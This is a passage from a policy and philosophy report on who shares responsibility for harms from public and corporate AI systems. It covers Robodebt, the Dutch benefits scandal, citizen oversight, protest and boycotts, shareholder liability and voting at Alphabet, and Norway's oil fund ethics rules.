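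A watchdog's effectiveness depends heavily on its powers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the departments misled his office. The tribunal that ruled against the scheme could help only the people who had appealed. Catherine Holmes's royal commission could compel witnesses to answer under oath, and it established within a year what officials had known, but by then the scheme had been over for more than three years.

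Court challenges need claimants who can afford to continue them. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse from Melbourne, challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court, and the department then cancelled the debt, which left the judges little to decide. The department tried the same tactic with Deanna Amato, but her case continued because she also claimed interest on money the government had taken from her tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid, which is publicly funded, represented both women. Voters who supported its budget therefore did more to end the scheme than many people who were angry about it, even if those voters had never heard of Robodebt.

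The press also helps oversee public AI. The Dutch parliament learned much of what it knew about the childcare benefits scandal from reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, who sometimes used documents the ministry had not given parliament. People who subscribe to a newspaper help fund this oversight, even if they mostly read the sports pages.

### A weaker and a stronger form of democratic control

How well citizen oversight works depends on a country's institutions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's 2024 FAccT conference paper, *Beyond Individual Accountability*, proposes two forms of democratic control over AI.

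The weaker form covers only the state's own systems and has three requirements. Citizens must know that a system exists, what it can do and why the government wanted it. The government must have specific legal authority to use the system, and may not treat it as an ordinary software purchase. A body independent of ministers must enforce the rules.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes the idea of this independent body from Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, who wanted a separate branch of government to audit and censure officials. Sun feared that a parliament would overuse such powers when its majority opposed the president and neglect them otherwise. Taiwan still has a branch of this kind, the Control Yuan. Countries that don't want to change their constitutions could set up an agency whose board the legislature appoints and cannot easily remove. The agency might have the power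 to restrict an AI system or switch it off.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that a government may keep some details of an AI system secret for national security, but sees no democratic justification for hiding a whole system's existence. Foreign governments can often discover such a system more easily than the country's own citizens can, so the secrecy may mainly keep citizens ignorant. Citizens also cannot debate whether a system is legitimate, or check that officials obey the law, if they don't know it exists. This rule is much stricter than Pasternak's, which lets a state hide anything its citizens could in principle accept.

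These requirements would have changed both welfare scandals. The Dutch tax office would have needed a law before it scored anyone, and some members of parliament might then have asked why nationality was on the list. In Australia, an agency that could order a halt would have been far more useful in 2017 than an ombudsman who could only make recommendations. But the Dutch parliament had passed the rigid benefits law, and most of its members wanted more severity. Democratic control does not protect an unpopular minority from harm that the majority knowingly supports.

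The stronger form, which is meant to help with this, extends to private companies' systems and gives a say to the people a system affects. One citizens' assembly would set the general purposes for which a country may use AI and would meet periodically. Smaller bodies would make binding rules for particular fields. For elderly care, the members might be older people, staff, home carers and care home managers, perhaps with a few seats for suppliers. Members wouldn't have to choose accuracy measures or training data, and they could question experts who disagreed.

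A body like this for childcare benefits could have given foreign parents a say. It would be harder to decide who counts as affected by a general-purpose chatbot. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also concedes that states are very unlikely to give votes to noncitizens, and hopes that international forums will settle some disputes. None of this would have given the parents in Minab any influence over the Pentagon. Voters with little time would probably do best to press for the weaker form, since it mostly means giving more power to existing institutions.

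### When there is a duty to resist

Oversight sometimes fails, or it works but nothing changes. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people may break the law openly and peacefully if the injustice is serious and clear and the normal appeals have failed. He saw this mainly as a permission. Henry David Thoreau thought people had a duty, though a limited one. He spent a night in jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax to a state that supported slavery and the war with Mexico. He wrote that a man need not devote himself to ending a wrong but must at least not give it practical support.

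The philosopher Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that each of the usual reasons for a duty to obey the law also supports a duty to resist injustice. If we should uphold just institutions, we should also try to repair unjust ones. If we must do our fair share in a cooperative scheme, we must not go along with one that exploits other people. If we must help strangers in danger when we can do so without unreasonable risk or sacrifice, we must sometimes help people whom the law endangers. And if we owe respect to fellow members of society, we must object when the state treats some of them as inferior.

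Delmas counts marches, strikes and lawsuits as resistance, along with some secret or offensive lawbreaking, such as leaking documents. She requires people who resist to respect others' basic interests and to look for the least harmful means that would work. One worry is that many people who resist are wrong. Someone who believes that a vaccination register is a plot against him may feel as strong a duty to sabotage it as a clerk feels to expose an unlawful debt scheme. Delmas expects people to take care in forming their views, but careless people usually don't realize that they have been careless.

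For most voters, the duty will rarely involve breaking the law. Lawful action ended both Robodebt and the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, although it took years. The case for disobedience is stronger for people who know what the public doesn't. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Australian welfare department, wrote to its most senior official to warn that Robodebt was taking money people did not owe, but the scheme continued. On Delmas's account, some of her colleagues who had seen the legal advice plausibly should have leaked it, since hundreds of thousands of people were at risk and the internal warnings had failed.

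Officials who expose harm by their own agencies risk years of prosecution. Richard Boyle, who worked at the Australian tax office, told journalists about its harsh debt collection in 2018. Prosecutors pursued him for more than six years, until a judge released him in 2025 without recording a conviction. Few accounts of the duty to help others require that much sacrifice, so a country that wants its officials to speak up has to reduce the risk they face. Voters can ask for better whistleblower laws, which demands far less of them.

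### Whether protest reduces what a citizen owes

Protest reduces a citizen's blame. Stilz argued in 2023 that a citizen who monitors her representatives and dissents has done her part. But under Stilz's earlier argument and Pasternak's, dissenters must still pay for repairs. Schwenkenbecher notes that, on Pasternak's account, even civil disobedience would not free someone from this duty if she otherwise kept participating in the state.

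There is a practical reason to charge even people who opposed a policy, though it seems harsh. Suppose Spain had owed 400 million euros for its part in the Iraq war, and forty million Spaniards had shared the cost equally, at ten euros each. If the nine in ten who opposed the war had been exempt, the rest would have owed 100 euros each. After a scandal, nearly everybody would say they had opposed the policy. A tax office could not check these claims, and the victims would wait longer for their money.

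Rafanelli's view is more lenient toward dissenters like Claudia, but they may still have to help repair the harm, so they could end up paying the same amount either way. It seems unfair for someone like Boyle to suffer for resisting and then pay an ordinary share of the repair as well. A state could remedy this by covering whistleblowers' legal costs and lost wages, which is easier than exempting protesters from tax. Successful protest also reduces the total compensation owed. If Australia had stopped Robodebt in early 2017, far fewer people would have needed compensation.

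### What protests, boycotts and lawsuits have achieved

The quickest success came in Britain in August 2020. Because of the pandemic, pupils could not sit their A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, instead calculated grades from teachers' rankings and each school's past results. The formula lowered about 39 per cent of the grades that teachers in England had proposed. For very small classes, which are more common in private schools, it relied on the teachers' grades, so those schools did particularly well. Pupils demonstrated outside the Department for Education, and four days after the results came out the government let them use their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

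It isn't certain how much the demonstrations contributed to the reversal. Scotland had already abandoned a similar method, pupils were preparing to sue, and Conservative members of parliament were hearing from angry families. The protesters also had advantages that benefit claimants lack. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. A Dutch mother who received a demand for repayment had no way of knowing that thousands of others had received one too.

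The campaign against SyRI took longer. Civil rights groups, two well-known authors and the trade union federation FNV challenged the system in court in 2018. The union also organized residents in the two Rotterdam neighbourhoods where officials were using it, and the city's mayor ended that project in 2019. The claimants won in February 2020, and the government did not appeal. The lawsuit stopped SyRI, but it may not have spared many people from harm, because the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had found in 2019 that the system had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud. The government can also still combine databases to look for suspects. Parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI" and which took effect in 2025.

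Boycotts have had less clear results. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because OpenAI's president had made a large donation to a fund supporting Donald Trump. It grew rapidly after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The administration had just broken with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported by TechCrunch, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before.

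That jump is well documented, but it lasted only days. The organizers soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, compared with about 800 million a year earlier, so the boycott did not stop the company growing. It may have influenced the contract. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance. Some OpenAI employees and many outside experts had also objected, so customers were not the only source of pressure.

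Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. At the time, Claude was also being used with Maven, the system that recommended the Minab site as a target for that same day. Probably few of the people who joined the boycott knew this, since they were acting on what they had read about one contract.

The most ambitious attempt is a lawsuit still in its early stages. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

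Private claimants under California's main unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to spend its own resources countering the practice it is suing over. But halting an industry would be a much larger step, and judges usually leave such decisions to legislators. So far the suit has brought publicity but has not changed what the companies build. If it survives the first challenges, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about the risks, and citizens could learn from those even if the claimants lose.

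## Whether shareholders share responsibility for a company's AI

If a court orders an AI company to pay for harm its systems have done, its shareholders will bear most of the cost, because their shares will be worth less. Charging them seems easier to justify than charging taxpayers, who can say they never chose their state, because most shareholders chose their company. But the law limits what shareholders can lose, and much of the stock market belongs to people who never picked a company.

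### The Air New Zealand crash

On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight over Antarctica hit Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The night before, airline staff had changed the route in the computer that guided the plane, and nobody told the crew, who thought they were flying down a wide, flat sound. The chief accident inspector blamed the pilots for flying low without being sure where they were. Peter Mahon, the judge who led a later inquiry, mainly blamed the airline's administrative procedures.

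Anna Stilz uses the crash in her 2011 article to explain how a company's liability reaches its members. It would be odd to resent the shareholders for the deaths, since none of them touched the navigation computer. But on Stilz's view, by choosing to join the company, they accepted a share of the task of repairing its wrongs. Because they made this choice, she doesn't need the argument she uses for citizens, which relies on what citizens have reason to accept.

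In 1979 the New Zealand government owned the whole airline, so any cost to its owner fell on taxpayers, who had not chosen to buy shares. Stilz's argument concerns people who buy shares, so this doesn't refute it. But people often own companies through a state or a pension scheme, and they then have much less choice about being owners.

It is also unclear which shareholders should pay, because shares change hands. Suppose a company releases a faulty medical chatbot in March, the harm comes to light in October, and the share price drops by a tenth. An investor who sold in June loses nothing, even though she owned shares when the company made its mistake. The man who bought her shares bears the loss. Stilz's argument can apply to him if buying shares in a company means taking on responsibility for its past actions, but it gives no reason to excuse the seller.

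### Founders, small investors and pension savers

Shareholders differ far more in power than voters do. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, control 52.7 per cent of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. They also sit on its board. Together they can replace the other directors, who can replace the chief executive and cancel a product. Their relationship to the company is much closer to that of Hobbes's landowner and steward than anything in a democracy is. If Alphabet sold a dangerous system and the founders knew enough to stop it, they could be to blame even on Lawford-Smith's strict view, because they could have made a difference.

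A small investor who buys $1,000 of Alphabet shares through an app also chose the company and can sell within minutes, so Stilz's argument fits her well. But she has almost no influence, and none if she bought the company's Class C shares, which make up 45 per cent of the total and carry no votes. She probably didn't fund the company either, since people who buy shares on a stock exchange pay the previous owner. In that respect she contributes less than a taxpayer, whose money goes to the government.

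A shareholder's aims may matter more. Unlike someone who subscribes to a chatbot to write letters, she wants the company to do well at whatever it sells, which brings her closer to what Kutz calls a participatory intention. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, most of her blame would still depend on whether she shared a wrongful purpose. Someone who buys Palantir shares because she wants the army to strike faster, whatever the risk to civilians, is more to blame than someone who buys them because the price is rising.

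The third kind of owner holds shares through a pension, like a nurse whose employer enrolled her in a scheme. Her savings go into an index fund, which holds shares in thousands of companies in proportion to their size. She picked none of them, and the fund's manager casts the votes. In Britain she could opt out of the scheme, but she would normally lose her employer's contributions. Stilz's argument hardly applies to her, because she joined a pension scheme, not Alphabet. Even if she accepted that her pension would rise and fall with the companies in it, accepting a financial risk is not the same as joining an organization.

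The nurse is more like a citizen, but she bears part of the cost anyway. If she has $50,000 in the fund and 4 per cent of it is in Alphabet, she owns $2,000 of the company, and a compensation bill that cut Alphabet's value by 1 per cent would cost her $20. The beneficiary-pays principle might justify this if some of her gains came from the wrongdoing. Otherwise, the best reason to charge her may be that companies can pay their victims only out of what belongs to their owners. She could also ask her scheme how it votes its shares. Some large fund managers, including BlackRock, have begun to let some savers choose a voting policy.

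### Why an investor with $1,000 can lose only $1,000

In most companies, shareholders have limited liability, which means that victims and lenders can take the company's assets but not the shareholders' other property. Suppose an AI company worth $100 million releases a system that causes $500 million of damage. The company pays out everything it has, and an investor with $1,000 in shares loses all $1,000. The victims do not recover the other $400 million. The investor would lose the same $1,000 if the damage were $50 billion.

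Limited liability matters less for the largest companies. Alphabet made a profit of $132.2 billion in 2025, so it could have paid for the second Robodebt settlement with less than one day's profit and the whole Dutch compensation scheme with about five weeks' profit. The rule matters more for start-ups, for subsidiaries that a parent company has given few assets, and for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

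Stilz's appeal to choice also supports the shareholder, who agreed to risk only the price of her shares. It may therefore seem unfair to ask her for more later. But the people her company harms never agreed to that limit. A bank that lends to the company knows about the limit and can charge a higher interest rate, while a patient whom the company's software misdiagnoses has no chance to bargain.

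The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a different rule for harms of this kind in 1991. As Hansmann and Kraakman, in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, restate it, each shareholder would owe her proportion of any damages above the company's net worth:

what she owes = her fraction of the shares × (damages − company's net worth)

In the example, the small investor would owe a hundred-thousandth of $400 million, or $4,000, on top of the $1,000 she has already lost. A founder with 30 per cent of the shares would owe $120 million. Under this rule each shareholder's bill depends only on her own holding, so people could go on trading shares without checking who the other shareholders are. Partners in a traditional firm do have to worry about whether the other partners are rich, because any one of them can be made to pay the whole debt.

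The main argument for the rule is that limited liability gives companies too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose $10 million of testing would cut the chance of the disaster from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It would reduce the expected damage by 4 per cent of $500 million, or $20 million, so it is well worth doing. But shareholders can lose at most the company's $100 million, so the testing saves them only about $4 million, and a company acting in their financial interest would skip it. If shareholders also owed the rest of the damages, the testing would be profitable.

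Two American law professors, Janet Cooper Alexander and Joseph Grundfest, replied in 1992. Alexander argued that a state that adopted the rule would struggle to enforce it because its courts often have no power over shareholders who live elsewhere. She thought a federal law might work. Grundfest argued that financial markets would get around the rule, for instance by moving risky shares to investors whom American courts can't reach. That objection is probably stronger now, since a good deal of the money in AI comes from foreign state funds.

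California made shareholders liable for company debts in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and it still had large companies and a working stock exchange. The economist Mark Weinstein later found no sign that share prices rose when the state switched to limited liability. This suggests that investors can accept such liability, but it is weaker evidence on whether victims could collect from the millions of people who now own shares in a large company.

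In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes to avoid the collection problem by making whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act liable, whether or not that person owned shares. Victims would usually need one lawsuit instead of thousands. A founder who sold before the wrongdoing became public would still be liable.

| Company worth $100 million, damage of $500 million | Limited liability | Liability in proportion to shares | Liability for whoever has control |
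|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with $1,000 in shares | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000 and owes $4,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Founder with 30 per cent of the shares and control | Loses $30 million | Loses $30 million and owes $120 million | Loses $30 million and owes up to $400 million |
| Victims | Go without $400 million | Go without whatever they can't collect from shareholders | Go without whatever the founder can't pay |

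Some writers, such as the libertarian lawyer Kinsella (2008), think the law should stay as it is. Kinsella asks why owning a share should make someone liable for what an employee does, when lenders, suppliers and other employees also help the company and owe nothing. One answer is that shareholders elect the directors and keep whatever profit is left over, so they should also absorb the losses. But people with non-voting shares get the profit without electing the directors, and the nurse gets it without any say. Kinsella's question is therefore a good reason to prefer LoPucki's rule.

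Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. They include people with asbestos diseases. Johns Manville, once the largest American asbestos company, went bankrupt in 1982, and in recent years the trust that took over its debts to victims has paid only about 5 per cent of the value of a claim. Such cases may be uncommon, partly because insurers often pay, but experience with other products is only a rough guide to catastrophes caused by AI.

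Verstein would make the state whose law created the company pay for the harm. American states compete for companies' registration fees, and they can attract more companies by protecting shareholders at the expense of victims elsewhere. A state that had to pay for the harm would have a reason to write fairer rules. Many American companies register in Delaware, which has only about a million residents, so the $400 million in the example would cost them about $400 each. These residents have some connection to the harm, since the fees help fund their government, but few could say which companies their state has registered.

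### What shareholders have asked for, and how they voted

Shareholders can also try to prevent harm. In the United States, someone who has held at least $2,000 in shares for three years can usually put a request to a vote at the company's annual meeting. The vote is normally only advice to the board.

In 2025 shareholders asked Alphabet for an independent report on how it checks whether customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes in ways that contribute to human rights abuses. The request received 4.5 per cent of the vote, according to *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI. PRI also records that a request the same year for an independent assessment of how Google's AI-driven advertising affects human rights received 14.29 per cent.

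In 2026, shareholders asked Alphabet to report on the risks it faced from gaps in its control over customers' and users' data. In a letter to other investors, published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, supporters of the proposal pointed to the cloud and AI services that Alphabet provides for military, security and border enforcement. The proposal received about 6 per cent of the votes. Another proposal, to add oversight of AI and its effects on human rights to the duties of the board's audit committee, received 3.7 per cent. Alphabet answered that its Risk and Compliance Committee, created the previous October, already helped to provide this oversight.

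These percentages understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders and a few other insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B shares are 6.9 per cent of all shares but have 58.9 per cent of the votes. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the rest of the vote by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board and subtracting those votes. The first two estimates in this table apply the same method to 2025, with about 8.4 billion Class B votes.

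| Request to Alphabet | Year | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on customers' surveillance and military use | 2025 | 4.5% | about 14% |
| Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 2025 | 14.3% | about 44% |
| Report on control of customers' and users' data | 2026 | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Formal board oversight of AI | 2026 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 2026 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
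| One vote for every share | 2026 | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Outside investors alone would have voted almost unanimously to end the founders' extra votes. But the AI requests would all have failed even without the Class B shares, the one about military use by a wide margin. The founders' control therefore explains only part of the result. Amazon has only one class of shares, and its shareholders also rejected the AI requests put to them in 2026. The most popular, on how data centres affect Amazon's climate targets, received 18.4 per cent of the vote.

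Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 7.6 per cent in 2026. It thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. That may be part of the reason. A fund manager voting on a human rights proposal is also being asked to care about people who aren't her clients, and her legal duty is to her clients.

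Some shareholder proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, agreed with only five of Amazon's twelve attempts to keep proposals off the ballot. The commission stopped reviewing most such requests for the 2026 season, and Amazon then left out all seven of the proposals it objected to.

At Microsoft's meeting in December 2025, shareholders rejected several requests about human rights, including one for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious abuses. Other pressure had already had some effect. In August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Employees protested, and in September the company cut the unit off from some of its cloud and AI services.

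At Palantir, a special class of shares can give the three founders just under 50 per cent of the votes even if they sell most of their stock. A resolution they opposed would need nearly all the remaining votes to pass. At Meta, the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, alone has about 61 per cent of the votes.

An investor who votes against a proposal for a report on military use can hardly say later that she had no way of finding out. She may have thought the company already published enough, but she had a chance to ask for more, which Dutch voters never had with the risk model. This counts most against large fund managers, who cast millions of votes and employ people to read the proposals.

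### Norway's citizens as shareholders

Norway puts its oil income into a state fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. The fund is worth about $2.1 trillion, or about $375,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. Its profits pay for about a quarter of the national budget. Norway's citizens are therefore also shareholders, through their state.

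Since 2004 the fund has had ethical rules. Some depended on what a company made, such as nuclear weapons or tobacco, and others on how it behaved. A company could be excluded if there was an "unacceptable risk" that it contributed to serious violations of ethical norms, for example in war. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and published recommendations, and the board of Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, made the decisions. Parliament had agreed unanimously that avoiding such companies was as important as earning money.

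In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli authorities had used the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The American government objected publicly. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, then learned that the council planned to look at technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. A United Nations rapporteur, Francesca Albanese, had reported that these three gave virtually the whole Israeli government access to cloud and AI technology, which improved its surveillance and analysis. The council had not yet found that any of them met the test for exclusion.

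According to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025), the seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15 per cent of the fund's shares, or almost $40,000 per resident. Stoltenberg feared that selling one of them would damage the fund as a broad index fund and threaten the welfare state. On 4 November 2025 parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the exclusion rules. The governing Labour Party needed centre-right votes because its usual allies opposed the suspension. The leader of the Greens said this meant that a big enough company could do whatever it wanted.

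The fund would, however, have received the market price for its Alphabet shares and invested the money elsewhere. Its gain or loss would have been the difference between Alphabet's future returns and those of whatever it bought instead, which could have been large either way. A fund without the biggest companies runs a greater risk of falling behind the market, and that is a legitimate worry when schools and hospitals depend on it. But the potential loss was much smaller than $40,000 per resident.

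Under the temporary rules, the council still looks for companies that violate the guidelines but can only report them to Norges Bank. The bank talks to the companies and votes at their meetings, and it may still sell its shares for ordinary investment reasons. At the end of November 2025 it announced that it would vote for the report on human rights risks at Microsoft, against management's advice.

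A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, proposed permanent rules on 15 October 2026. According to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), a report from the Norwegian School of Economics, the fund would normally first try to influence a company as an owner, and could exclude it if that failed. The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them.

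Tollersrud (2026) adds in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* that the council's advice would no longer be public. The bank would still publish the names of the companies it excludes, and its reasons. So Norwegians would learn which companies the bank drops, but not when the council had warned of a serious risk and the bank kept the shares, the cases they would most need to know about in order to object.

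Two other proposals affect AI more directly. Under the first, the bank would have to consider whether an exclusion left the fund broad and diversified, as the consultant Schjerva (2026) points out in the opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* The largest technology companies might then become too big to exclude, although their size is one reason to hold them to account. The committee also proposes that selling a generic product should not normally lead to exclusion when a customer uses it for serious violations. Cloud storage seems to be a generic product, and a general-purpose language model probably is too. A system built to rank targets is not, so the rule would protect some suppliers of military AI more than others.

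Amnesty International's October statement, *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*, describes the plan as the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in twenty years. The right-wing Progress Party answered that the fund exists to secure the welfare of future generations, not to serve foreign policy. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the government will make its own proposal after a public consultation. Stoltenberg has told the trade union confederation that the new rules, from 2027, will build on United Nations and OECD standards for business (LO, 2026). The temporary rules apply until then.

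A Norwegian voter is many steps removed from a harm abroad. She elects a parliament, which instructs a ministry, which instructs a bank, which owns a percent or two of a company, which sells cloud services to an army. She is hardly to blame for the harm. But the decision to keep the shares was unusually public. Ministers said openly which companies they wanted to protect and why, and members of parliament voted on it in those terms. The Dutch and Australian governments never gave their voters that much information. If citizens authorize any of the state decisions discussed in this report, Norwegians authorized the decision to keep these shares, and by Stilz's argument they would be liable for part of any repair the companies' owners turn out to owe.

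Norwegians also have more power than most owners, because they can vote for parties that promise to change how their country's fund is run, next in the 2029 parliamentary election. A pension saver in an index fund has to hope that her manager votes sensibly.

### Selling or staying

A shareholder who objects to what her company does can sell her shares or keep them and vote. Selling ends her membership, so she will not share the cost of later wrongs. It has little direct effect on the company, because somebody else buys the shares and the company's bank balance stays the same. If enough people refused to own the shares, the price would fall and the company would find it harder to raise money. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have calculated that investors who sell on ethical grounds have had too small an effect to change what companies do.

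Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared voting with selling shares in a 2022 model and found that voting leads to better results if most investors care at least a little about the harm. Each voter with a diversified portfolio loses only a few cents if a company cleans up, so even mild concern for the victims is enough to make her vote for it. They assume that the majority of shareholders can decide, which isn't true at Alphabet and Meta, so the argument for keeping shares and voting is much weaker there.

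People are more likely to notice when a large, famous shareholder sells. Washington publicly complained when Norway sold its Caterpillar shares, which it would not have done over a private investor's sale. But the reaction also did Norway some harm, and there is no clear evidence that Caterpillar changed its business as a result.

A shareholder that keeps its shares has more influence if the company believes it might sell them. The Norwegian committee's plan to engage first and exclude later depends on this. If Alphabet is too big for the fund to realistically sell, and the founders' extra voting power keeps the fund from outvoting them, then Alphabet has little reason to listen. The fund would own billions of dollars' worth of the company, and its only real means of pressure would be publicity. That may have some effect, since the bank publishes how it intends to vote and other investors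 pay attention.

Someone who cares mainly about not taking part in a wrong has a better reason to sell. On Kutz's view, it doesn't matter that another investor will take her place. A shareholder who stays to change the company differs from one who stays for the dividends, because she doesn't share the aim she is fighting. But any shareholder can say she is staying to change the company. The claim would be more convincing from a fund that files proposals and votes against directors who ignore them than from someone who votes once a year and keeps the profits.

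Selling shares doesn't cancel anything an investor already owed the people the company harmed. An investor who held shares in a surveillance company for ten years and sold at the peak keeps her gains, and the sale leaves the victims no better off.

### Companies that say they work for humanity

OpenAI's 2018 charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. If that means the companies act on the public's behalf, perhaps the public shares responsibility for what they do.

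A company's word isn't enough to show that it acts in the public's name. People outside the company didn't choose its directors or give it a mandate, and they can't vote the directors out if they dislike its plans. The company resembles Steinhoff's protection agency, whose unwilling client could say that he never hired it. In Dorfman and Harel's terms, a company might act *for* people without acting in their name.

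A company's declared purpose can still create duties for the company. Someone who says she is looking after a child's money takes on duties to the child, and the child does not become liable for her mistakes. Similarly, a company that says it works for everyone gives everyone a reason to ask how well it is doing so, but the company is still responsible for its own debts. Its declared purpose also gives shareholders less reason to object if it spends some of its profits on compensation for harm. OpenAI, for example, used to warn investors that it would be wise to view their money in the spirit of a donation, and people who invested on those terms can't reasonably object to such spending.

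The companies act on the public's behalf in a fuller sense when a government hires them. When the American military used Claude with Maven, it spent public money and acted under its own legal powers. Anthropic's link to American citizens was the contract, and that link would have been the same if the company had said it only wanted to make money.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to build their purpose into their structure. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Anthropic set up a trust that can choose a majority of the company's board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. These arrangements give a few people a duty to consider everyone else, but the public elects none of them. OpenAI's foundation is also a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California, each elected only by voters in their own state, can step in if it neglects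 its mission.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit named in its founding documents. Directors owe no duty to someone merely because she has an interest in that benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over the balancing. In a company on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. A pension fund with a large enough stake could therefore ask a judge to enforce the commitment to that public benefit, while a family the company harmed could claim damages but could not enforce the commitment.
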